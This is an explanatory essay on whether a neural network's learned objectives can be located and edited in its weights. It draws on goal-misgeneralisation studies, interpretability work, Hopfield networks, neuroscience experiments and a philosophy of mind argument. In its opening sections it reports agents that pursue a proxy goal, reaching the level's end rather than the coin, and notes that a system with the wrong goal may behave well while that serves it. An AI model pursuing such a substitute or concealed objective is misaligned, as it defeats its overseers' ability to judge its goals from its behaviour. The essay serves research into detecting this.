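# Whether a neural network's learned objectives can be found and edited in its connection weights

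## What it means to find and change an objective in the weights

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each value it receives from earlier units by a number called the weight of that connection, adds the products and a constant of its own, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Activations vary with the input, but the weights, also called parameters, stay fixed after training, so they store whatever the network keeps from its training.

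A training procedure sets a network's weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples and computes a score, which is either a loss to minimize or a reward to maximize. It then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to improve the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly at once. If L is the loss and w is any one weight, a step replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Fine-tuning means running more of these steps on an already trained network, usually with narrower data. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which shows how much fine-tuning changed each weight.

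GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and the training procedure doesn't label any of them. Researchers want to know whether what a network has learned to pursue is stored in particular weights, and whether changing those weights reliably changes what it pursues. Answering these questions requires defining "pursue", "stored in" and "reliably".

### Training objective and learned objective

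The training objective is the score that training optimises. The learned objective is what the trained network pursues, and the two can differ widely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun by reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward that the agent collects by acting. The agents received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

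During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had called for the same actions and earned the same reward, and they differed only once the coin was moved. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but scores badly and appears to optimise some other reward. An agent that simply falls into pits has a capability failure instead.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tries to define precisely when an agent appears to pursue a goal. It compares two quantities for a path τ that the agent followed. The first, p_agt(τ), averages over many possible rewards how likely an agent pursuing each reward would be to take that path. The second, p_dev(τ), does the same over fixed rules of behaviour that have no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a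 small grid world, the calculation gave a policy that headed for the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and a policy that got stuck a probability of about 0.07. The sums are intractable for anything as large as CoinRun, so there researchers judge by watching what the agent does.

In this game, goal generalisation improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

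We can identify a learned objective by testing the network where the candidate objectives favour different actions and seeing which one it follows. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a larger scale. They trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape at a time, then presented them with 276 pairs of objects and counted which object each agent reached first over 100 episodes. If an agent has something like a stable objective, one score per object should predict its choices. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object was reached first more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, although training had not required the agents' choices to be consistent in this way.

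Which objective an agent learns is harder to predict. Brown and Young's agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour. In one maze used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The rewards in these experiments were consistent with either objective, so the outcome depended on the network's architecture and training history.

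Behaviour is also limited evidence of a system's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of skill, and that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when good behaviour serves that goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the first problem by checking that the agent performs well where the candidate goals agree and scores well on the suspected substitute goal where they differ. The second problem is a large part of why people want to look inside the network.

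### What could count as an objective inside a network

The CoinRun experiment shows that "go right" describes the agent's behaviour, but not whether anything inside the agent should be called a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without pursuing anything. The paper uses "optimizer" only for a system that searches through options and ranks them by an objective "explicitly represented within the system". It calls the objective an observer would infer from behaviour the "behavioural objective", which even a bottle cap has in a trivial sense. Langosco and colleagues claim only that their agents have behavioural objectives.

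An objective would be easiest to edit if the network stored an explicit description of it, separate from a general planning procedure. We would then expect the weights to contain a small part that sets the target and a much larger part that does the searching. Overwriting the small part should redirect the agent in every situation while leaving its skills intact. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes making this edit in advanced AI by finding the network's search process and its internal concept of what we want, then pointing the search at that concept.

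Critics commenting on his post doubted that the two pieces can be separated so cleanly. The chess program Stockfish combines search with very specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move leads to a win. Those shortcuts would stop helping if its goal were instead to maximise its number of pawns. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal; in a maze, for example, straight-line distance helps with reaching any point. The disagreement turns on how much of a network's competence is specific to one goal. If most of it is, rewriting the target produces a network that pursues the new goal badly.

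A network might instead hold a set of evaluations that score outcomes such as getting a coin or reaching a wall. The relevant weights would run from units that detect features to units that compute a score. Changing a few of these weights would shift the trade-offs between outcomes by degrees, and there would be no single target to overwrite. The CoinRun agents contained a component of this kind, because their training method pairs an "actor", which chooses moves, with a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was touching the wall, yet in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor carried on through it. Anyone who took the critic's evaluations for the agent's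 objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

The remaining possibility is a collection of habits triggered by particular situations, such as jumping at a gap or moving right on open floor. Reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and enough habits strengthened by the same reward can look like a single goal to an observer. These habits would be scattered across the weights. Editing one would change the agent's behavior only in the situations that trigger it. Mixtures of all these arrangements are also possible.

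Arghal and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell an objective from knowledge or a habit. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations, to recover a coarse map from a language model moving through a grid. The map included the approximate location of the goal square, but the prompt contains the grid, so the map may only represent the model's surroundings. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. To me that looks more like a habit of moving towards keys than planning for a single target, though a muddled plan could produce the same moves.

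### Three claims in "it is located here"

Localisation is the claim that a particular set of weights or units carries a particular piece of learned content. It combines three claims. The set is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is switched off, necessary if the behaviour disappears when the set is switched off, and specialised if switching it off has little effect on anything else.

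Most work on the first two is about circuits, which are sets of network parts that jointly perform a task. Researchers switch off, or "ablate", a part, for instance by replacing its output with an average. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses necessity and sufficiency in the sense above. Other papers use the words differently. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a part counts as sufficient if swapping its activations between a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject shifts the verb prediction to match. A part can pass that test even if it depends heavily on the rest of the network.

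*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that the entire network is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a useful claim also has to be about a small set of weights. The paper isolates small sets that, on their own, predict the next word-piece from only the current one. Removing them drastically damages the model's language ability in general. These weights are therefore sufficient for a narrow task but not specialised to it, so deleting them does not remove that task while leaving the rest of the model intact.

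The parts of a network that together perform a task can also be individually unnecessary. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and identifies 189 attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text) involved in doing so. Those heads alone did better than the intact model, yet no single head of the main kinds identified was necessary, presumably because other heads compensate when it is removed. A random set of heads did far worse. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) builds its tests around this kind of comparison, because removing almost any large piece of a network breaks something. All of these results concern skills, and none locates an objective.

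### Why one weight means nothing alone

Suppose a tiny network outputs how strongly to move right. It has two inputs, one that is 1 when a coin is visible and one that is 1 when a wall is visible, and each is 0 otherwise. Between the inputs and the output are two ReLU units, called hidden units. Here are three versions of this network.

| Version | Unit 1: weights from coin, wall | Unit 1: weight to output | Unit 2: weights from coin, wall | Unit 2: weight to output | Output: coin only | Output: wall only | Output: both |
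|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Units swapped | 0, 0.5 | 6 | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 0.2, 0 | 10 | 0, 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The behaviour is identical in every row. The wall contributes 3 and the coin 2, which you find by multiplying the weight going into each unit by the weight coming out. Someone who looked only at the output weights would wrongly conclude that the wall counts six times as much as the coin in the original, and that the coin counts for more in the rescaled version.

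A network with one hidden layer computes the sum over its units j of a_j·σ(w_j·x + b_j), where x is the input, w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and constant of unit j, σ is the fixed function and a_j holds the outgoing weights. Reordering the units does not change the sum. Because ReLU satisfies σ(αz) = α·σ(z) for any positive α, multiplying w_j and b_j by α and dividing a_j by α also leaves the output unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. A ReLU layer of d units therefore has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten units) and a free scale factor for each unit. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) adds that reordering preserves the output for any σ, but rescaling does not for smooth S-shaped functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

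Localisation is still possible, because some unit carries the wall's influence in every row. But the claim has to be about combinations of weights, and "unit 2" in one network has no counterpart in another trained from a different random start. Real networks are more complicated, since superposition lets them represent more features than they have units.

### Rank-one changes and LoRA adapters

Between two layers, the weights form a matrix W, which turns an input list x into the output Wx. The simplest structured edit adds a rank-one matrix to W. This matrix is built from an input direction v and an output direction u, and it adds u to the output in proportion to how much of v the input contains.

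Suppose, for example, that W is the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns its input unchanged, and that v = (1, −1) and u = (2, 1). Multiplying each entry of u by each entry of v gives a change with rows (2, −2) and (1, −1), and adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (3, −2) and (1, 0). The edit adds u to the output, multiplied by the input's dot product with v. For the input (1, 0) the dot product is 1, so the output changes from (1, 0) to (3, 1). For (1, 1) it is 0, so the output is still (1, 1). The same is true of every input whose two entries are equal, even though the edit altered all four weights, so the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much an edit does.

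A LoRA adapter is a sum of a few such rank-one changes, found by training rather than by a person. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing at first. The rank, r, is the number of rank-one changes in the sum. For matrices in GPT-3 with a full rank of 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two can be enough for fine-tuning on a task. Specifying a rank-one change to a square matrix of that size takes 24,576 numbers, compared with about 151 million for an arbitrary change. Across the whole model, LoRA could cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

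An adapter can be merged into W₀ and later subtracted again, which makes it attractive for the present question: everything that fine-tuning added sits in one small removable object. The catch is that the experimenter put it there. LoRA forces the change to be low-rank, so a compact adapter is weak evidence that ordinary training would store the same thing compactly. The adapter also works only together with W₀, and may do little more than redirect abilities that the frozen weights already hold. (The rescaling problem returns as well: multiply B by five, divide A by five, and BA is the same.)

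### Four tests of an edit

An edit is a deliberate change to weights meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. For example, an edit might be meant to make the CoinRun agent seek coins. Editing differs from steering, which changes activations while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

- **Efficacy:** the target changes. The agent goes to the coin in the levels used to design the edit.
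- **Generalisation:** it changes in new situations, such as unfamiliar levels with the coin on a high ledge or back near the start.
- **Specificity:** little else changes. The agent still jumps gaps and dodges enemies.
- **Persistence:** the change lasts through further training.

Testing whether an edit generalises should help distinguish the possible forms of an objective, since a rewritten target should carry over to new levels and a rewritten habit mostly should not. The edit must also be specific, because an agent too damaged to run to the right would also stop running to the end of the level, which could be mistaken for a change in its objective.

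Persistence gets less attention, and most of the evidence comes from edits to facts. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that facts added by editing survive later fine-tuning less well than facts learned in the original training. The hypothesized reason is that an edit concentrates a fact in one layer, while ordinary training spreads it over several. Persistence also depends on the editing method. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning removed more of the edits made with the AlphaEdit method than of those made with MEMIT. In one case, where MEMIT was used to edit 1,000 facts into GPT2-XL, the measured success of the edits rose by 3.37 percentage points after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

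The nearest evidence for objectives comes from Brown and Young, though it concerns training rather than editing. Preferences their agents acquired in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. If the explanation offered for facts also holds for objectives, an objective that ordinary training has spread through a network would be hard to remove, and a local edit to it would be easy to undo.

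## Hebb's rule and the Hopfield network: memories spread over every connection

The idea that learning changes connections came from the study of brains. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell better at firing the second. The junction between the two cells is a synapse, and its strength is the biological counterpart of a weight. In artificial networks, Hebb's rule usually takes the form Δw_ij = η·x_i·x_j, where x_i and x_j are the activations of the two units and η is the step size. The rule uses only the activity at the two ends of a connection, unlike training on a loss, which requires a score for the whole network.

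Hebb thought that cells that often fire together would link into a "cell assembly", so that activity in part of it would spread to the rest. One cell could belong to many assemblies.

Karl Lashley, who had taught Hebb, spent three decades trying to locate memories in the brain. He trained rats to run mazes or tell shapes apart, destroyed part of the cortex, and tested which habits survived. In the mazes, the loss depended mainly on how much cortex he destroyed and hardly at all on where. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), his 1950 summary paper concluded that memories are spread out within functional areas of the cortex and that a memory trace is not an isolated connection from an input to an output. In his frustration, he sometimes felt that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley,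 Karl (1890-1958)*).

Lashley's lesion experiments are evidence against a single small store for maze habits, but they don't establish that the memory is spread out. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, so an animal that loses one kind of cue still has the others. Lesions would therefore have much the same effect on several local stores, one for each sense, as on a single spread-out store.

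The two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group, made it a general doctrine that an artificial network's knowledge is spread over its connections. On this view, a network stores connection strengths that re-create a pattern when part of it appears, rather than a copy of the pattern. The same strengths serve many patterns, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon later based an argument against discrete beliefs on this fact. In one simulation, McClelland and Rumelhart trained a 24-unit network on distorted examples of three categories, labelled dog, cat and bagel, and a single set of weights came to encode the typical pattern for each.

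### Storing patterns in a Hopfield network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network simple enough to work through on paper. Every unit connects to every other unit, with the same weight in both directions, and each unit has the value 1 or −1. To update unit i, the network adds up w_ij·s_j over all the other units, where w_ij is the weight between units i and j, and s_j is the current value of unit j. Unit i becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if the total is zero. A pattern of values is stable if no update would change any unit.

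Storing a set of patterns means applying Hebb's rule once to each of them:

w_ij = Σ_μ x_i^μ·x_j^μ

Here x_i^μ is the value of unit i in pattern μ, and no unit connects to itself. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if their values in that pattern match and subtracts 1 if they differ.

To see why this works, put a network of N units into one of its stored patterns, ν. The total reaching unit i is then

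Σ_{j≠i} w_ij·x_j^ν = (N − 1)·x_i^ν + Σ_{μ≠ν} x_i^μ·Σ_{j≠i} x_j^μ·x_j^ν

The first term on the right comes from pattern ν itself, because x_j^ν·x_j^ν equals 1 for each of the other N − 1 units. It always pushes unit i towards its stored value. The second term is crosstalk from the other patterns. If those patterns are few and unrelated to ν, most of its products cancel and every unit keeps its value.

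Hopfield also showed why the network settles. Its energy is minus the sum of w_ij·s_i·s_j over all pairs of units. When units update one at a time, no update can raise the energy, so the network keeps changing until no single change would lower it further. If it starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it will usually settle into the intact one.

### Removing a memory that has no location

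Take four units and store two patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1).

| Connection | Added by (1, 1, 1, 1) | Added by (1, 1, −1, −1) | Weight | Weight after subtracting the second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Both patterns are stable under the weights in the fourth column. In (1, 1, −1, −1), for example, unit 3 receives 2 × (−1) = −2 from unit 4 and nothing from the others, so it stays at −1.

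Suppose someone wants to delete the second pattern by finding the weights that hold it. Only two connections have nonzero weights, and both patterns depend equally on each, so cutting either one harms both memories equally. Each of the four zero weights is the sum of a 1 from one pattern and a −1 from the other, so a zero here doesn't mean that the connection learned nothing.

Subtracting the second pattern's products works much better. All six weights become 1. In (1, 1, 1, 1) every unit now receives a total of 3, up from 2, so the first memory is more secure than before. In (1, 1, −1, −1), unit 1 receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is opposite to its value, and the same goes for the other three units. The first update breaks the pattern. The network then slides into (1, 1, 1, 1) or its mirror image (−1, −1, −1, −1), depending on which unit updates first. (Mirror images of stored patterns come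 free in these networks, because reversing every sign leaves every product unchanged.)

Someone who knows a memory's pattern can therefore remove it exactly, even though it has no particular location. The subtraction changed every weight in the network, far more than any cut would have, but it removed only the second pattern. The removal also generalises, since no starting state leads to that pattern any more.

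This exactness depends on the storage rule being a sum. Each stored pattern adds a rank-one change to the weights, with self-connections left out, and that change doesn't depend on the other patterns. (Rank-one edits to facts in language models resemble adding one stored pair.) In gradient descent, by contrast, each step depends on the weights produced by all the earlier steps, so subtracting the steps that one example caused doesn't give the network that training without that example would have produced.

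A Hopfield network that only recalls memories has no objective, but its weights can also hold one. In 1985 Hopfield and David Tank chose the weights so that the energy of a state measured the length of a travelling salesman's route, plus penalties for impossible routes. The network then settled towards short routes. Because Hopfield and Tank had written the objective in by hand, they knew which connections depended on the distance between each pair of cities. Anyone with that knowledge could easily change what the network minimised by rewriting those weights.

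### Overload, damage and unlearning

Crosstalk limits how many patterns a Hopfield network can store. For P random patterns, its typical size is √((P − 1)(N − 1)), while the useful term has size N − 1. With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, crosstalk is about 221 and the useful term is 999, so crosstalk almost never flips a unit. The margin shrinks as the network stores more patterns. In 1985 the physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that recall fails at about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for a network of 1,000 units and 499,500 connections. Just below this limit, fewer than 2% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong, but just above it the network can no longer recall any of its patterns.

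Damage has a milder effect. If someone cuts half the connections of the 50-pattern network at random, the useful term falls to about 500, but crosstalk also falls, to about 156. Fewer than one unit in a thousand is then pushed to the wrong value, and further updates can correct many of those. Researchers call this graceful degradation. It matches what Lashley saw, because the loss depends on how many connections are cut and not on which ones. His results can therefore be explained without a hidden memory store, though this does not show that rat cortex works like the network.

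Storing patterns by Hebb's rule also creates stable states that nobody stored, such as blends of three real patterns. In 1983 Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer tried to weaken these false memories by "unlearning". They started the network in a random state, let it settle, and subtracted from each connection a small fraction of the product of its two units' values. Many repetitions suppressed the false memories and made the real ones more equally accessible. This is the subtraction from the four-unit example in smaller steps, but the experimenter doesn't check which state is being subtracted. Unlearning helps because random starts often end in blends. Too many repetitions weaken the real memories as well, and the method can reduce false memories overall but cannot target a chosen memory.

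### New training over old

Shared weights cause much worse interference in networks trained by gradient descent. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a network 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems involving two. Within the first few passes through the new problems, the network could no longer solve most of the old ones, an effect they named catastrophic interference.

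A second experiment compared the network with people at learning one list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones. People still remember roughly half of the first list afterwards, but the network lost practically all of it.

Catastrophic interference happens because each training step is calculated only from the current examples, so the loss doesn't register damage to earlier answers that depend on the same weights. Mixing old problems in with the new ones largely prevents this damage. Interference threatens an edit's specificity, because training in one new behaviour can disturb unrelated ones, and its persistence, because later training can disturb the edit.

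### Erasing a motor skill from mouse cortex

Removing one memory from a brain requires reaching the particular synapses that changed when the animal learned. In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues found a way to do this by targeting dendritic spines, the small bumps on nerve cells that carry most of the excitatory synapses in the cortex. Spines grow as their synapses strengthen. The researchers used an engineered protein, AS-PaRac1, which gathers in spines that have recently grown or formed and makes them shrink when exposed to blue light.

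*Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes the experiment. Mice with the protein in their motor cortex learned to stay on a rotating rod. In the upper layers of the cortex, training remodelled about 15% of the spines in about 16% of the neurons. The team then shone blue light on the motor cortex, and the mice lost much of what they had learned. Mice that carried only a red marker protein kept the skill under the same light.

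The erasure was also specific. When the team shrank spines that a different motor task had strengthened in the same region, performance on the rod did not suffer. A related experiment mapped the spines strengthened by training on the rod and on a beam. Rod training had not strengthened more than half of the spines that beam training did, whereas repeating the rod training after an erasure strengthened many of the same spines again. The two tasks shared more neurons than synapses, so the skills would be harder to tell apart from the cells alone, which is a reason to look at connections rather than units.

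According to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, light disrupted the skill if it came straight after training or one day later, but not two days later. Hayashi-Takagi's team suggested that by the second day the label marked spines that had grown spontaneously. The method therefore tags synapses soon after they change, rather than searching a brain for an old memory. Similarly, a researcher who kept a copy of a network from before fine-tuning can see which weights changed.

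Haruo Kasai, whose laboratory led the work, concluded in a University of Tokyo statement, *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain*, that each memory is recorded in "a specific strongly connected circuit". The erasure partly supports this, because it shows that the skill needed at least some of those spines, but it does not show that they were enough. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* points out that the method cannot reverse the disruption, so nobody could switch the same synapses back on and see whether the skill returned. The mice lost a skill, but the experiment did not test whether they still tried to stay on the rod.

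### How reward selects which connections strengthen

Hebb's rule by itself cannot explain why an animal comes to seek anything. It strengthens the link between cells that fire together whether the result is water or a shock. The usual remedy is to add a third factor, reward:

Δw_ij = η·(r − r̄)·x_i·x_j

Here r is the reward received and r̄ is the reward expected. Joint activity at the two ends of a synapse now only makes it eligible for change. The synapse then strengthens if the reward is larger than expected and weakens if it is smaller. Dopamine is the leading candidate for the third signal, since many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is larger than the animal expected.

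Suppose a rat hears a low tone, happens to go right, and finds water it did not expect. The synapse from "low tone" to "go right" was active at both ends, so it strengthens. The synapse from "low tone" to "go left" does not change, because the rat did not go left. If the reward is 1, the learning rate η is 0.1, both activations are 1, and the expected reward equals the current weight, the weight rises from 0 to 0.1 after one rewarded trial, 0.19 after two, and about 0.65 after ten. It levels off at 1, the size of the reward, so the weight becomes an estimate of the reward for going right when the tone is low.

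This is the standard account of how synapses come to hold what is worth pursuing, but the synapse stores only a record of an action that was rewarded. Thirst makes water a reward, and the rule takes that from elsewhere in the brain. The learned action can persist after the reward loses its value, as Christopher Adams showed in 1982. He trained rats to press a lever for food and then paired the food with illness. Rats with moderate training pressed less afterwards, but rats with long training kept pressing. Rewriting the learned synapses of the second group would change a habit without changing the animals' taste for the food.

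### Reading a trained rule from synapses, before and after it changes

If reward strengthens synapses, someone with the right instrument could read an animal's training from them. Xiong, Znamenskiy and Zador (2015), in *Selective corticostriatal plasticity during acquisition of an auditory discrimination task*, tested this on connections from the auditory cortex to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. Rats heard a burst of overlapping tones and had to go to the left or right port for a reward, depending on whether the tones were low or high. To measure synaptic strength, the researchers made the cortical cells sensitive to light, triggered their fibres with a flash, and recorded how steeply the striatum's response rose.

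They first recorded from the left striatum of living rats as they learned to go right for low tones, because the left side of the brain directs movement to the right. Synapses at sites tuned to low tones strengthened by 30% on average, with no significant change at sites tuned to high tones. Learning a visual task with the same movements produced no significant change either. When some of the rats trained on the visual task went on to learn the auditory task, synapses at the same sites strengthened by 36%.

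The striatum receives signals about low and high tones in neighbouring bands, so training should leave a slope in synaptic strength from one side to the other. Xiong and colleagues looked for this slope in brain slices from 14 more rats, seven trained to go right for low tones and seven trained to go left for them. The slope ran in opposite directions in the two groups. They used its direction in a single slice from each rat to infer which rule the rat had learned, and were right for all 14, which would happen by chance about six times in 100,000. The individual slices were still noisy, and the slope was statistically significant in only six of them.

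The bands made this possible because they showed the researchers in advance which synapses served which tones. The hidden units of an artificial network have no fixed order, so they offer no such guide. The slices also held a rule linking sounds to movements rather than an objective, since all 14 rats were after the same reward.

Six years later, Ghosh and Zador (2021), in *Corticostriatal Plasticity Established by Initial Learning Persists after Behavioral Reversal*, asked what happens when the rule changes. They first repeated the result in mice, correctly identifying which rule each of 16 mice had learned. Another 14 mice learned one rule, scored above 80% for four to six sessions in a row, and then learned the opposite rule to the same standard. They took about as long to learn the second rule (12.5 sessions) as the first (12.9 sessions).

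The slope stayed the same, though it should have reversed if these synapses stored the rule the animal was following. In 12 of the 14 mice, the first rule could still be read from the slice, even though the animal had given it up. Using the synapses to infer current behaviour would have given the wrong answer for those 12 mice. The method had made no errors before, but only because the earlier animals were all still following the first rule they had learned. CoinRun had the same problem, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

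Ghosh and Zador suggest that a separate circuit may handle the reversed rule. Another possibility is that the synapses onto different types of striatal cell changed in ways their measurement could not distinguish. There is also evidence that this part of the striatum has less to do with choosing than the first experiment implied. Guo, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Stable representation of sounds in the posterior striatum during flexible auditory decisions*, found that fewer than 13% of the sound-responsive neurons there encoded the link between sound and action. But the area does play some role, since silencing it impairs performance on such tasks and stimulating its inputs from the cortex biases the animal's choice.

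Ghosh and Zador note that keeping the first association in place might also be how a brain avoids catastrophic interference. This complicates editing, because an animal or a network can behave in a completely new way while the old pattern remains intact in its connections and could perhaps affect behavior again.

### Gallistel's objection that synapses are not the store

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel rejects the premise behind all these experiments. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), written with Adam King, and in later papers, he argues that brains store quantities. A desert ant that wanders in search of food and then runs straight home must have kept a running total of distances and directions. Animals in conditioning experiments learn how many seconds pass between a signal and its outcome. A memory has to store such numbers in a form that later computations can use.

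Synaptic strength seems badly suited to storing an interval. It depends on how often two events occurred together, how far apart they were in time, how large the reward was, and more. Many different histories therefore produce the same strength, and nothing downstream could recover the interval from it. Gallistel thinks the store is more likely to be a molecule inside the cell, perhaps something like RNA. He cites work by Fredrik Johansson and colleagues (2014), who stimulated the inputs to single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets. The cells learned to pause their firing after the trained delay, although the input carried no pattern that could have marked the time.

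One reply is that no single synapse has to store the interval. If different cells become active at different delays after a signal, strengthening the synapses of those active when the outcome arrives records the interval across the whole group. This explanation works for many tasks, but the ferret experiment was designed to rule it out. Artificial networks provide another reply, because they store facts and quantities in their weights alone. This shows that weights can store such information, but whether brains store it the same way remains open.

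Hoshiba and colleagues review an experiment by Ryan and colleagues (2015) that partly supports both sides. Mice learned to fear a box and immediately afterwards received a drug that blocks the lasting strengthening of synapses. Later they showed no fear of the box. But when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during training, the mice froze. The memory had apparently survived without the strengthened synapses, as Gallistel would expect. Hoshiba and colleagues reply that synaptic strengthening still seems necessary for an ordinary cue, such as the sight of the box, to activate those neurons.

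The dispute is then about whether the connections store a memory or only provide access to it. The spine-shrinking experiment can't settle that either, because destroying the connections to a store would impair a skill just as destroying the store would.

An artificial network certainly stores its memories in its weights, but Gallistel's point about lost histories still applies. In the four-unit network, a weight of 2 could come from two different patterns or from one pattern stored twice, and a weight of 0 could mean that no pattern was stored or that two patterns cancelled out. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the other weights and sometimes also needs to know what the network was trained on.

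## Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network: whether shared weights can hold separate beliefs and desires

A Hopfield network stores all its memories in the same weights. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory worked in a similar way, people would have no beliefs or desires of the kind we ordinarily suppose. They did not claim that human memory does work this way, and they expected some readers to find the conclusion absurd enough to count against neural networks as models of the mind.

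If the argument is sound, a network that spreads its storage in this way contains no separate desire for anyone to find or edit.

### The argument

Philosophers use "folk psychology" to mean the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They call beliefs and desires "propositional attitudes" because each is an attitude, such as believing or wanting, towards a proposition, such as that it is raining.

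According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", the view that attitudes such as beliefs and desires are discrete, have meanings, and cause behaviour and other attitudes. Discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one attitude at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

Their example for desires is Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to make her go. According to folk psychology, she could have both desires and yet go today only because of the second. Folk psychology also treats which desire caused her to go as a factual question, usually with a definite answer.

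The argument then runs as follows.

1. Folk psychology is a theory, and beliefs and desires are things that the theory posits.
2. The theory is committed to propositional modularity.
3. In a widely distributed network, no separate part represents any one proposition. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition helped to cause a particular output.
4. If such networks give the best account of human memory, nothing in us fits folk psychology's description of a belief or a desire.
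5. Beliefs and desires, so described, therefore do not exist.

The last step needs care, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Nobody concludes from Ptolemy's errors about the planets that there were no planets, but chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs, like phlogiston, would turn out not to exist, because nothing in the network resembles them closely enough, though they admit that this is a judgement call.

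They also restrict the third premise to networks that researchers offer as theories of thinking itself. A network that only describes the hardware running some more orderly program would not count against the existence of beliefs.

### Two networks that differ by one proposition

To illustrate the third premise, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which classifies simple sentences about animals as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five constants. Eight input units encode the animal and the other eight encode the property. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

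Network B had the same design and training, with one sentence added to the training set, "Fish have eggs". A dash in the table marks a combination in neither training set.

| Property | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
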